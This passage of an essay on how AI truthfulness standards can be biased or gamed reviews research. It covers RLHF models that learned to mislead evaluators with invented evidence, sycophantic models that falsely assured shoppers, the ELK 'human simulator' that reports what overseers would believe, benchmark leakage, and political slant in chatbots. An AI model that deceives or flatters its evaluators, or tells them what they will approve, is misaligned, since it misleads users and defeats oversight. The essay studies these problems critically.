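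Namjoo and colleagues achieved 68.9 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50, with a simple formula based on six surface features of the answers, such as their length. The most useful feature was the number of negative words, probably because the true answer to a question about a myth is often that nothing happens. They have published a reduced set of 476 of the 790 pairs, in which the six features barely help to identify the true answer. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) also reports evidence that the questions have leaked into training data.

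A model can do well on *TruthfulQA* because it has good information, because its training data included the answers, or because it has learned what accepted answers look like. Training a model on such a test could raise its score without making it more truthful.

### Learning to convince

The panel in the opening example makes the same five mistakes whatever the model does. Real evaluators also read the model's arguments, and a persuasive argument can lead them into new mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training produces such arguments. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method OpenAI used for InstructGPT.

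They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to look at the passage, the model's answer and its argument, and decide which of two answers was right. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it. Both groups earned more for correct decisions.

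Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the passage model, each with a different reward model. One reward model was based on the general preferences of people who compare chatbots on a public website, and the other on judgements of answers to this kind of question. The table shows how the evaluators' decisions changed after training. Its last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after.

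| Training signal | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passages, task-specific judgements | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the passages and spent slightly longer on the programs than before, so they had not become lazier. After training, the passage model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. In one case it produced economic statistics that the evaluator cited as a reason to agree. When the team rewarded a model for being correct instead of seeming correct, its accuracy rose and it misled people far less often.

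Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since argued, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, that bugs in the training setup may explain much of the experiment's result. Their post, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, reports that the training code cut each passage from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to 482, so the model usually could not have found the answer. The reward model did not see the passage. A model trained this way cannot learn to answer correctly and can only learn to sound more convincing. When the critics reran the original code, the model chose the same answer letter about 98 per cent of the time.

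Chandna and colleagues then supplied full passages, used a newer model and had it reason before answering. This time accuracy rose along with the reward. They repeated only the version with general preferences and did not rerun the part with human evaluators. They found a milder form of the same fault in the programming task, where the code had cut off about 30 per cent of the problem descriptions. They would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of that result. The original team replied that such cuts are common in practice and that real evaluators don't have time to check long documents either.

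The dispute is about how widely the finding applies. The trained models misled people who had the passage in front of them, but they learned to do so when neither the model nor the reward model could determine the truth. When the full text was available, the critics' model did better by answering correctly. Training on approval is therefore most likely to produce persuasive errors on questions that evaluators cannot check, which are also the questions where a shared standard would rely most on evaluators' opinions.

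The critics say that the incentive to mislead has already affected commercial systems, though these were trained on users' reactions rather than paid raters' judgements. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), it flattered users so much that it became unreliable. The same paper describes an analysis of Anthropic's training data, in which raters tended to prefer answers that matched the user's existing beliefs.

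Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured the effects of training models for user satisfaction alone. The models acted as shopping assistants for customers who wanted a particular feature, such as 5G. The assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature in a third of cases, showed that it lacked the feature in another third, and left the question open in the rest. Before training, a model based on Meta's Llama 3 claimed that the product had the feature in 11.8 per cent of cases where it did not and 20.9 per cent of cases where the information was missing. After training, those rates rose to 67.9 and 84.5 per cent. Across all cases, the share of accurate reports fell from about 71 to 44 per cent.

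The researchers also estimated what the model "believed" from the probabilities it assigned to answers on multiple-choice questions. These estimates changed much less than its claims did. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become more "uncommitted to reporting" the truth than confused about it. They used small models and a reward that had little to do with accuracy, so the size of the effect does not carry over to a standard run by careful evaluators. But an evaluator who saw only the falling accuracy might have thought the model needed information that it already had.

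*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that asking models "Are you sure?" changed their answers in 4 to 11 per cent of cases, although the question contains no new information. The paper suggests that training has taught models to treat a challenge as a sign of error, but this is an inference from their behaviour, because the paper did not examine their internal workings. A second attempt can also correct a real mistake, so a person who asks the question cannot easily tell whether the model has corrected an error or changed its answer only because it was challenged.

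### The human simulator

Evaluators who have the relevant facts can at least catch a persuasive error afterwards. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, considers a system that uses facts its evaluators never see. The report's main example is a vault that holds a diamond.

An AI system guards the vault by operating many mechanical devices in combinations too complicated for a person to follow. Its predictor takes a possible sequence of actions and works out what the vault's camera will show afterwards. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, and the system carries out the actions that lead to the best-looking one. Usually that video shows a diamond sitting safely on its pedestal. But some sequences might end with a fake diamond on the pedestal, or with a camera someone has tampered with, and their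 videos would look just as good.

To predict what a tampered camera will show, the predictor must account for the tampering, so the information that the diamond is gone is somewhere in its calculations. The natural solution is to add a "reporter", a component that uses those calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. The developers train it on simple cases, where people can follow everything that happens and are sure of the answers.

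Training could produce two kinds of reporter, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator and the human simulator. The direct translator converts the predictor's information into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, for example, the translator locates the diamond and reports whether it is in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video and reports that. The two give the same answer whenever the person would be right. If a theft is hidden well enough to fool the person, the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

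The training cases contain no such thefts, so both reporters get full marks. If the people who label the cases make mistakes, the simulator scores higher, because it reproduces the mistakes and the translator doesn't. The same thing happened in the opening example, where copying the panel earned 100 marks and the better answers earned 96. Scott Alexander describes a comic version on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. A person asks a supposedly superintelligent model for an important insight. The model calculates what the person is most likely to believe and answers that all problems are the fault of the person's outgroup, and the person is delighted.

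Installing more cameras would help for a while. Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on this because a more capable system might find ways around the cameras, and because they think it is dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from its own security system. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses another approach, which is to reward reporters that respond to what is really happening. If the diamond is safe in one situation and stolen in another but the videos are identical, the human simulator must give the same answer in both, while a direct translator can tell them apart. To use this approach, a developer would need pairs of situations that look alike but differ in reality.

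The vault is a thought experiment, and "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" deliberately looks for the worst case. The paper considers it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would go on to answer hard ones honestly, since the predictor has already worked out the facts and translating them may be the simplest thing to learn. But it argues that good marks from evaluators would not show which reporter a developer had. The shopping assistants show a milder version of this gap. Their claims differed from the model's own estimates, but the researchers could check them against the product information.

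### Judging methods instead of conclusions

All three problems seem to come from judging answers by what evaluators already think. A standard could instead require a system to use sound methods and express the right amount of confidence, whatever it concludes. Evans and colleagues partly do this by allowing cautious statements even on settled questions. An AI system could say that the Earth seems flat to it, provided it adds that almost every scientist disagrees. A system could then still give the four lost answers in the opening example as minority views.

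The usual measure of whether confidence is right is calibration. A system is calibrated if, among all the statements to which it gives a probability p, a fraction p are true:

P(true | stated confidence = p) = p

Calibration alone does not bring back the four answers. The model that copies the panel is right 95 times out of 100, so it is perfectly calibrated if it gives every answer a confidence of 95 per cent. The standard also has to reward a system for being informative. One common way is to penalise each answer by the square of the gap between its stated confidence and the result, where the result is 1 if the answer is true and 0 if it is false.

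Suppose the model gives one of its four better answers a confidence of 0.9. If the panel decides the result, it marks the answer false and the penalty is 0.9² = 0.81, which the model could have avoided by giving a confidence of 0. If an experiment decides the result, it shows the answer is true and the penalty is only 0.1² = 0.01, compared with 1 for a confidence of 0. Such a standard therefore protects true minority answers only when something other than the evaluators' opinion settles the question.

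Mathematicians can often check an answer without relying on expert opinion. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks whether each step of a formal proof follows from the steps before it, and it will accept a valid proof even if every mathematician had thought the theorem false. Proof assistants can also check proofs that referees can't fully verify. Referees spent years on Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, and could say only that they were 99 per cent certain of it. Hales and his colleagues completed a machine-checked version in 2014. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended, and to decide which theorems are worth proving.

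The weaker a check is, the easier it is to pass with a wrong answer. Tests are a weaker check than proofs because they cover only the cases that someone tries, rather than every case. Wen and colleagues rewarded their programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because their evaluators relied on a few simple tests. After training, the model wrote wrong programs that passed every test the evaluators thought of. One of these programs passed only 26.8 per cent of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3 per cent, but its errors were easier to find because it was easier to read.

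Some medical claims can be checked without relying on doctors' opinions. If a system estimates that certain patients have a 20 per cent risk of bleeding, hospital records will eventually show whether a fifth of them bled. A standard that judged methods rather than conclusions would also have left room for the bacterial explanation of ulcers, but such explanations can take years to settle. AI systems have to be trained before then, so evaluators fall back on published conclusions.

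MedHallu, a medical benchmark that Namjoo and colleagues also examined, pairs the conclusion of a published paper with a false answer written by a language model. Using six surface features, they ranked a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen false one about 82 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for *TruthfulQA*. A system trained on those pairs could learn a lot about how medical conclusions are worded.

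In policy disputes, there may never be a known result to check an answer against. Nobody can observe what employment would have been if a government had not raised the minimum wage, and economists disagree about which studies come closest to showing it, so choosing a method can mean choosing a side. Evans and colleagues suggest that a system could still report what surveys of economists have found and summarise the arguments, as a well-informed journalist would. Evaluators can check these claims, though Evans and colleagues admit that a system could be selective with its evidence.

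A precise probability does not solve this either. Evans and colleagues distinguish giving a probability from being unconfident. Their example is a statement that, after considering all the evidence, God is exactly 72 per cent likely to exist. The number leaves room for doubt, but the statement implies that no further evidence would change that figure, so evaluators could call it negligent. On minimum wages, an honest system might have to say that it has little confidence in its own estimate.

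Raters may not reward that kind of answer. *The Polite Liar* (2025), a philosophical paper, claims that raters often prefer a confident answer that is slightly wrong to an accurate one with caveats, because the confident answer seems more complete. If so, training a system on raters' preferences would work against a standard that requires calibration. Too many caveats are also a nuisance, and Hilton proposed that a system hedge only where most people would find it reasonable. He suggested a target of keeping 99.9 per cent of unhedged claims free of negligent falsehoods.

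### When professed uncertainty misleads

A rule that allows any sufficiently cautious statement assumes that caution is harmless. Evans and colleagues write that lower confidence always makes a statement less likely to count as a negligent falsehood, because it encourages the listener to look elsewhere. Collman disagrees, arguing that people treat a system's doubts as evidence when the system is known to be capable and well informed.

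Suppose a medical system has answered a parent's detailed questions about a dozen vaccines. When the parent asks whether one of them causes seizures, the system replies, "I have no idea, though the consensus is that it doesn't." The parent may well conclude that the question is more complicated than doctors admit, or that doctors are following one another. Yet the system has described the consensus accurately and made no confident claim that an evaluator could mark as false. Collman adds that leaving something out can have the same effect if the listener would have expected the system to mention it.

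People also adjust to a system's wording. In another of Collman's examples, a system is right 80 per cent of the time when it reports "very low confidence". Regular users will come to read the phrase as about 80 per cent, however the standard defines it, but new users will take it literally and be misled.

A calibration requirement can catch some of this, because it penalises too little confidence as well as too much. If 95 per cent of the claims that a system rates at 50 per cent turn out to be true, its ratings are too low. But calibration is averaged over many claims, so a system could give 50 per cent to ten true claims about vaccines and ten false claims about astronomy and still pass, because half of the twenty are true. The parent would be left in doubt about vaccine claims that the system could have confirmed.

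Evaluators could detect this by testing each subject separately, or by asking comparable systems the same questions and looking for one that is unusually unsure about vaccines. Both methods work only on subjects where the evaluators or the other systems have reliable answers. On other subjects, evaluators couldn't distinguish a system that withholds its conclusions from one that hasn't reached any.

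## How a standard of accuracy can be biased

The panel can truthfully claim to be right 95 per cent of the time and still be biased, if all its mistakes favour the same party. A model that copies those mistakes learns to favour that party too. If the mistakes favoured no political side, copying them would make the model slightly less accurate but no more partisan.

A standard can also be biased even if it contains no errors. Evaluators choose which claims to check, how literally to read them, whose statements to treat as evidence and how much proof to require, and any of these choices can introduce bias.

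### Choosing what to check

PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, grades statements on a six-step scale from True down to Pants on Fire. Its page about the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, *Jan. 6*, has a scorecard covering 105 checks. PolitiFact graded none of the claims True, three Mostly True and one Half True. The other 101 received one of the three lowest grades.

People have said many true things about that day, but readers rarely need a fact-checker to confirm them. Choosing doubtful claims to check makes sense for a news site, and becomes a problem only if a developer treats the verdicts as a fair sample of all claims. Suppose two parties each make 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false. Fact-checkers examine 50 of the false claims from one party and 10 from the other, and grade all 60 correctly. A model's training data would then include five times as many falsehoods from the first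 party, although the two were equally accurate.

If fact-checkers rate more of one party's claims false, that does not prove they selected claims unfairly, because that party may say more false things. To find out whether it does, they would have to check claims drawn at random from both parties.

### Reading claims strictly or loosely

In July 2021 Donald Trump said of the Capitol attack, "There were no guns whatsoever." PolitiFact reviewed the case files of about 430 defendants, found several whom police accused of bringing firearms, and rated the claim False (Settles, 2021, *Jan. 6 defendants were armed with guns, other weapons, documents show*). That October, Joe Biden said patients should be certain that vaccinated health workers "cannot spread" COVID-19 to them. PolitiFact found that vaccination made spreading the virus much less likely but not impossible, and rated the claim Half True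 (Jacobson, 2021, *Joe Biden overstates how well vaccines prevent person-to-person virus spread*).

Both statements are absolute, so a few counterexamples refute them if they are read literally. On a looser reading, Trump meant that hardly any rioters had guns and Biden meant that vaccinated workers rarely pass on the virus. Critics see a double standard in reading Trump strictly and Biden loosely. A defender could reply that Trump's "whatsoever" should be taken literally, but Biden's "cannot" is arguably stronger, since it rules out even the possibility of transmission.

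Two other verdicts complicate the charge. In *Fact Check*, written for the site Lead Stories, Tereszcuk (2021) read Biden's October sentence strictly and called it incorrect. In December Biden urged people to get vaccinated "so you do not spread the disease to anyone else", and PolitiFact rated this Mostly False in *Biden says that vaccinated people can’t spread COVID-19* (Sherman, 2021). By then the omicron variant was spreading and the evidence against his claim had grown, so the lower grade doesn't necessarily mean that PolitiFact had become stricter. Three verdicts can't establish a pattern either way. A proper test would give raters many comparable claims with the speakers' names removed.

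Small differences in grading matter more once researchers turn the grades into data. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (AlDahoul and Zaki, 2026) tests AI fact-checkers on older PolitiFact claims. It counts True and Mostly True as true, False and Pants on Fire as false, and drops claims with grades in between. Under that rule, a dataset would include Trump's sentence as false and leave out both of Biden's. Evaluators could avoid some of this by giving each sentence two grades, one for its literal wording and one for what the speaker probably meant. Both men's sentences would then be graded false as worded.

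### Whose word counts

AlDahoul and Zaki studied whether AI fact-checkers doubt a claim more when the person posting it has a lower-status job. In their most controlled test, they attached each claim to an invented profile and changed only the job, for instance from line cook to accountant. They also compared models before and after post-training, the stage at which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant.

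Of six model families, only the two trained with Tülu 3, a published recipe that anyone can reuse, came to doubt lower-status posters more than higher-status ones. The effect was under one percentage point. Before training, one of those models had doubted higher-status posters slightly more. It could identify the poster's job equally well before and after training, but after training a lower-status job made it doubt the claim more. None of seven commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google doubted lower-status posters more.

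All seven models did become more doubtful when a profile showed that fact-checkers had rated two of the person's earlier posts false. Doubt rose by between 1.3 and 7 points in the six models that gave ratings on a 100-point scale. A person's record is reasonable evidence, but it also reflects any bias in how fact-checkers choose what to check. If they scrutinize one party more closely, its supporters will receive more False verdicts, and an AI system that takes these into account will be more doubtful of their later claims.

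### How much proof is enough

Evans and colleagues want to penalise statements that are "unacceptably likely to be false", which requires someone to decide what is acceptable. Suppose that accepting a false claim does harm c and rejecting a true one does harm b. An evaluator who thinks the claim has a probability p of being true does the least expected harm by accepting it when

p > c / (b + c)

If accepting a falsehood is as harmful as rejecting a truth, the evaluator should accept any claim that is more likely than not. If accepting a falsehood is four times as harmful, the threshold rises to 80 per cent. Two evaluators could therefore agree that a pesticide is 70 per cent likely to be killing bees but disagree about whether an AI may say that it is, because one is more worried about ruining farmers and the other about losing the bees.

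The amount of evidence required for a claim should depend on the stakes. A claim that a drug is safe should need more proof than a claim that a film opens on Friday. But evaluators may ask for more proof whenever a claim helps the side they oppose, and sincerely believe they are doing so because the stakes are higher.

Evans and colleagues allow cautious statements on unsettled questions. This helps less than it might, because somebody has to decide which questions are unsettled. People on each side of a dispute often think the other side has no honest case, and an evaluator who thinks this would reject even a carefully hedged statement for the other side.

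### Political slant from training on facts

All these choices involve disputed claims, so a developer might hope to avoid bias by training only on plain facts. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, using four datasets: *TruthfulQA*, claims drawn from Wikipedia, science questions, and 4,000 everyday facts and falsehoods written by language models. They trained reward models to score the true answers above the false ones, starting from three sizes of Pythia, a family of models with openly documented training text. They ran each of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size five times.

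They then had the reward models score TwinViews, a set of 13,855 pairs of political statements. Each pair has a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, both written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was told to keep them similar in length and style. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is that investment in clean energy will create jobs, and the right-leaning one is that subsidies for it waste taxpayers' money.

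In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements got the higher average score. The gap was usually bigger in bigger models. It also varied by topic and sometimes reversed. The table combines the overall slant from the researchers' statistical analysis with their adjustment for each topic.

| Topic | Side with the higher score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Labour unions | Left | 0.23 |
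| LGBTQ+ rights | Left | 0.12 |
| Renewable energy | Left | 0.11 |
| Climate change | Left | 0.07 |
| Minimum wage | Left | 0.01 |
| Taxation | Right | 0.03 |
| Death penalty | Right | 0.15 |

These gaps are small. Under the rule that reward models use to turn scores into preferences, a statement that leads by 0.23 points is preferred about 56 per cent of the time. Fulay and colleagues also tested three reward models that other developers had trained on people's general preferences. Those models leaned left too. On climate change, left-leaning statements led by 1.37 points, enough to be preferred about 80 per cent of the time. The models differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that human preferences may be a larger source of slant than facts.

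Political content in the training data does not seem to explain the slant. Fulay and colleagues found that about 2 per cent of *TruthfulQA* and less than 1 per cent of each other dataset touched on politics, and the slant still appeared when they removed that material before training.

The bias could also come from wording. If false statements and right-leaning statements both used more negative words, for example, a reward model could learn to score both lower. To test this, the researchers trained a much simpler model that used only runs of up to three words. On the machine-written facts, it leaned the same way as the reward models, so wording may well explain that part of the result. On the other three datasets, there was no clear match. The simpler model would miss subtler cues of style, including any in the political statements, which GPT-3.5 wrote.

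The left-leaning statements might also be more accurate. This is plausible for some statements about climate, but it can't fully explain the slant, because many of the pairs are about values. One pair contrasts a woman's right to choose an abortion with the view that abortion should be illegal, and no evidence could make either statement more accurate than the other. No one graded the TwinViews statements for truth. Researchers could have raters from the left and the right do so, then check whether the slant persists in pairs that the raters consider equally accurate.

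Joshi and colleagues' idea of a truthful "persona" suggests another possible cause. If the writers who are most reliable about science also tend to favour unions and renewable energy, a model may have learned to associate accuracy with those opinions before anyone trains it on facts. Rewarding factual statements would then also raise the scores of those opinions. Bigger models might absorb more of these associations, which would fit the results, but Fulay and colleagues did not test this and leave the cause open.

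Nobody seems to have repeated their experiment directly. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025), the nearest later evidence, classified 88,110 responses from 11 models. Measures of political bias often changed when questions were reworded, and a popular quiz, the Political Compass Test, exaggerated the bias of some models. Models trained to follow instructions still generally leaned further left than models without that training. But this training also rewards helpfulness and avoiding harm, so the finding can't isolate the effect of rewarding truthfulness.

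### Slant in the chatbots people use

In June 2026 the *Washington Post* put more than two dozen political questions to six leading models, using a method developed by researchers at Stanford and Dartmouth. The newspaper switched off personalisation and asked for 30-word answers, which journalists marked as left-leaning, right-leaning or mixed. OpenAI's model made left-leaning arguments on almost every question and took a right-leaning position only once, according to *Nagy chatbot-teszt* (2026), a report in the Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság. Its answer on Citizens United favoured revisiting the 2010 Supreme Court ruling, which freed companies and unions to spend on political campaigns.

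The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93 per cent of its answers. Grok and Gab's Arya, whose makers present them as conservative alternatives, leaned left more often than not. Thirty-word answers leave little room for a second view, though Gemini's usually included one. The test measured only which side's arguments appeared, so an accurate answer and a false one could get the same mark.

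Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36 per cent of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The study's 90 per cent failure rate on elections combines errors, bias and poor choice of sources, so it does not measure bias alone.

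News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that when ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini gave biased answers, they favoured the left, whereas Grok mainly favoured the right. That conflicts with the *Post*'s result for Grok. The two teams asked different questions and scored the answers differently, and Grok may have changed between the two tests. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that only Grok had shifted noticeably with the politics of Washington.

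The tests also define an unbiased answer differently. Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025), in *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, compared ChatGPT with the average American and found that their values differed. The *Post* looked for a mixture of arguments, and quizzes measure distance from a centre that their designers chose. A chatbot that matched the average American would share that person's factual mistakes, and might look right-wing in Denmark. Researchers in Denmark asked several chatbots to take positions on statements from Danish election questionnaires and concluded that chatbots were biased and unsuitable for political advice, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026).

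Together, these tests suggest that most mainstream chatbots probably lean left, at least by American standards. They don't show how much of that lean comes from values and how much from following evidence that one side rejects.

### Kosovo, Crimea and Cyprus

In territorial disputes, the sides are often governments. In *When chatbots become 'answer engines'*, Mehmeti (2026) describes a 2025 study she led for Hibrid.info, a fact-checking project in Kosovo. Her team put 100 prompts to ChatGPT, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek and the Russian chatbot Alice about Kosovo's independence, the wars of the 1990s and other Balkan disputes, with Crimea and Cyprus for comparison. They entered each prompt in a new chat so that earlier answers could not affect later ones. They checked the replies for accuracy, measured how similar they were in meaning and interviewed experts to help interpret the results.

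Most answers were broadly accurate. ChatGPT and DeepSeek did best, though both made some errors and invented some details. Alice refused or evaded more questions than the others and departed further from the accepted account, especially on politically sensitive topics.

ChatGPT and DeepSeek often gave very similar answers, particularly about Kosovo, even though the American and Chinese governments disagree about its status. This is some evidence that chatbots don't simply repeat their home government's position. But the agreement doesn't show that both were right, since the two models may have learned from much of the same text.

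The team also asked three of the questions in six Balkan countries. ChatGPT's and DeepSeek's answers changed little between countries. Alice replied in Russian in some countries and refused to answer in others, although every prompt was in English. Three questions are too few to reveal a policy, and Mehmeti says the study does not establish any coordination between developers and political actors.

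The study also had to choose a standard of accuracy. Whether Kosovo is independent depends partly on facts, such as who governs it and which states recognise it, and partly on what makes a state legitimate, so a Serbian team might have checked the same facts and marked some of the answers differently.

### Equal approval as a test of neutrality

Trump has issued an executive order calling for neutrality, the obvious remedy for a slanted standard, but developers need to know what it means in practice. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, argues that a neutral system can change people's minds. He describes an experiment from early 2024 in which talking about politics with language models made people up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Biden, although nobody had told the models to persuade them. Developers could train that effect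 away, but people sometimes have good reasons to change their minds, and a system trained to prevent this might hide facts or lie.

Stray instead proposes "maximum equal approval", which involves asking people on each side of a dispute whether an answer fairly includes their perspective. The best answer is the one the most people approve of, provided the same percentage approves on every side. Here is how it might work, with invented figures, for the question of whether the state should execute murderers.

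| Answer | Approval among supporters | Approval among opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Gives only the case for abolition | 15% | 95% |
| Declines to discuss the subject | 30% | 30% |
| Gives both cases equal space | 72% | 72% |
| Gives both cases, with more on wrongful convictions | 74% | 88% |

The third answer wins because the only other answer that both sides approve of equally, refusing to answer, has far less approval. The rule correctly ranks refusal low, since it satisfies few people on either side. The fourth answer is harder to rule out, because more people on each side approve of it than of the winner, but strict equality excludes it. Stray also describes the goal as the highest approval that all sides can reach together. That could mean a developer should compare answers by their lowest approval on any side, in which case the fourth would win by 74 to 72. This looser rule pleases more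 people but would let a system satisfy one side more than the other on every issue.

Either version suits the death penalty debate, which is largely about values and where the aim is to describe each view in a way its holders recognise. Someone still has to decide which groups count as sides. People who know how the survey works could also withhold their approval to shift the answer towards their own view.

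### When one side is wrong

Now suppose the dispute is over whether childhood vaccines cause autism. Large studies have found no link. One answer reports this and explains sympathetically why some parents suspected a link. Of those who accept the studies, 90 per cent approve of this answer, compared with 40 per cent of those who don't. Another answer falsely says that experts are divided, and 60 per cent of each group approve of it. The second answer wins under both versions of the rule.

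The accurate answer might score better in a real survey. Stray's survey asks people whether an answer includes their view fairly, and they could say yes even if the answer goes on to reject that view. He also offers the method as a default for when nothing more specific is known, and a great deal is known about vaccines. A developer could therefore screen out inaccurate answers and apply equal approval to the rest. This would remove the false claim that experts are divided, but the screening would depend on a standard of accuracy, so it would bring back any bias in that standard.

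Another way to test for neutrality is to give a system matching tasks from opposite political sides and see whether it does them equally well. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses Anthropic's version of this test, Paired Prompts, to try to train even-handedness. It generates 3,240 new pairs of prompts, answers them from four viewpoints ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and labels each training answer with its viewpoint. The model is then asked for an "UNBIASED" answer when it is in use. Equal quality is a reasonable goal for essays on the death penalty, but on whether vaccines cause autism, it would mean arguing equally well for a true claim and a false one.

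Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, thinks the search for neutrality is misguided. Citing Fisher and colleagues, he accepts that systems might approximate it, for instance by declining to take sides, setting out the main views, or admitting to a leaning. All three are workable for questions about the death penalty. With vaccines, declining to take sides leaves a parent uninformed, giving both views equal weight misleads her, and admitting to a "leaning" makes a research finding sound like a political preference.

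Hagendorff argues more broadly that a system trained to be honest and harmless must lean left. An honest system will follow the scientific consensus on climate and vaccines, and so contradict claims that are more common on the far right. A harmless one will prioritise preventing harm and unfairness, values that psychologists associate with liberals, while developers do not tell it to honour loyalty, authority or tradition. He concludes that people who call the result a bias misunderstand what developers set out to do.

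The argument about honesty is persuasive where the evidence is strong and one party disputes it. There, a system that gave both sides equal weight would be less accurate, and it would mislead people, including supporters of the party it was trying to be fair to. But "must" goes too far, because Fulay and colleagues' reward models favoured the right on taxation and the death penalty, and an honest system would also have to contradict people on the left who exaggerate the dangers of nuclear power.

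The argument about harmlessness concerns values, and conservatives have a fair complaint about it. By Hagendorff's own account, developers have built in some moral priorities and left out others that many of their users hold. A company may defend that choice, but the evidence on climate change can't justify it.

Conservatives also have reasons to be wary of consensus sources. Hagendorff supports his case with psychological research that links conservatism to rigid thinking and prejudice, and the academics who produce such research are mostly on the left. Their findings may still be right, but few people in the field have a political motive to look for mistakes in them. Expert bodies also mix findings with recommendations. Epidemiologists can estimate how much closing schools would slow an infection, but epidemiology can't settle whether that is worth the lost schooling. A standard that treats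 both as "what the experts say" gives a policy preference the authority of a finding. Some critics have built their own sources in response, such as xAI's AI-written encyclopedia, Grokipedia.

A developer could judge an AI system's factual claims by the evidence and its descriptions of values by whether people on opposing sides approve of them equally. On the minimum wage, the developer would use evidence to decide which estimates of job losses the system should report, and equal approval to judge how it describes the arguments over whether higher pay justifies those losses. But a union economist and a restaurant owner could accept this approach and still disagree about which studies to count.

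## How the choice of sources shapes the answers

A chatbot that answers a question about the minimum wage has to use some studies and ignore others. Its developer, search companies, publishers and the model itself all help determine which ones it uses. This selection can change the answer without adding any false statements.

### From library to answer

Suppose a café owner asks a chatbot whether a rise in the minimum wage reduced employment in her state. The developer first selected sources months earlier, when it assembled the training text. If it collected many newspaper articles but few economics journals, the model will mostly have learned how journalists describe the research. Publishers can also limit the collection by blocking the software that gathers web pages.

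The model may answer from what it learned in training or search the web. If it searches, it can find only pages in the search company's index. Ranking software orders those pages, and the model opens a few near the top and picks passages to use. It may miss a relevant study on the fourth page of results.

An AI company may also pay to use some publishers' articles and exclude other sites. It writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that its software adds to every conversation without showing them to the user. An instruction to prefer government statistics, for instance, could lead the chatbot to leave out a restaurant association's survey.

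| Step | Who decides | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | The developer, and publishers that block its software | Little, unless the developer publishes its data or filters |
| Search results | The search company | The pages it returns, but not what its index lacks |
| Ranking and quotation | The search company's software, then the model | The pages cited, but rarely the ones passed over |
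| Licences and exclusions | The developer and the publishers | Often that a deal exists, seldom its terms |
| Standing instructions | The developer | Whatever it publishes or users manage to extract |

A few developers explain what they exclude. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which introduces a model for European languages, describes how the model's developers filtered Russian state propaganda, including websites under EU sanctions, out of the training text. Readers who think the developers removed too much can at least see what they were trying to remove and dispute their reasons.

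### How WebGPT collected its evidence

Although it describes an early model, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) documents most of these steps. OpenAI gave GPT-3 a text-only browser in which it could search Bing, follow links, scroll and copy passages. The model then had to write an answer from the question and the passages it had copied. Bing's ranking determined which pages appeared first in its searches, and OpenAI removed all results from Reddit and Quora so that the model could not copy answers from them.

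Raters compared pairs of answers to the same question. They judged whether each claim was supported by a reliable reference or was common knowledge, and they could also rate how trustworthy the references were. Nakano and colleagues did not ask them to research whether the claims were true, which would have been difficult and subjective. Five of the 56 contractors OpenAI hired for the project supplied about half the data, so those five strongly influenced what counted as a good source.

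The method worked fairly well. Raters preferred WebGPT's answers 56 per cent of the time when comparing them with answers from people using the same browser, and 75 per cent of its answers to *TruthfulQA* were true. But WebGPT still quoted some very poor sources. When asked whether a person who dreams of something and makes a wish will succeed, it answered that the power of thought can make wishes come true.

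Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure rewards a model for cherry-picking references that raters will find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the overall evidence. If WebGPT had answered the café owner by quoting only studies that found job losses, a rater could still have marked every claim as supported.

The best version of WebGPT had many chances to find such references. It made 64 separate attempts at each question, and a reward model trained on the raters' preferences picked the winner. Suppose each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of turning up a source that was convincing but unrepresentative. The chance that at least one attempt would find one is

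1 − 0.95^64 ≈ 0.96

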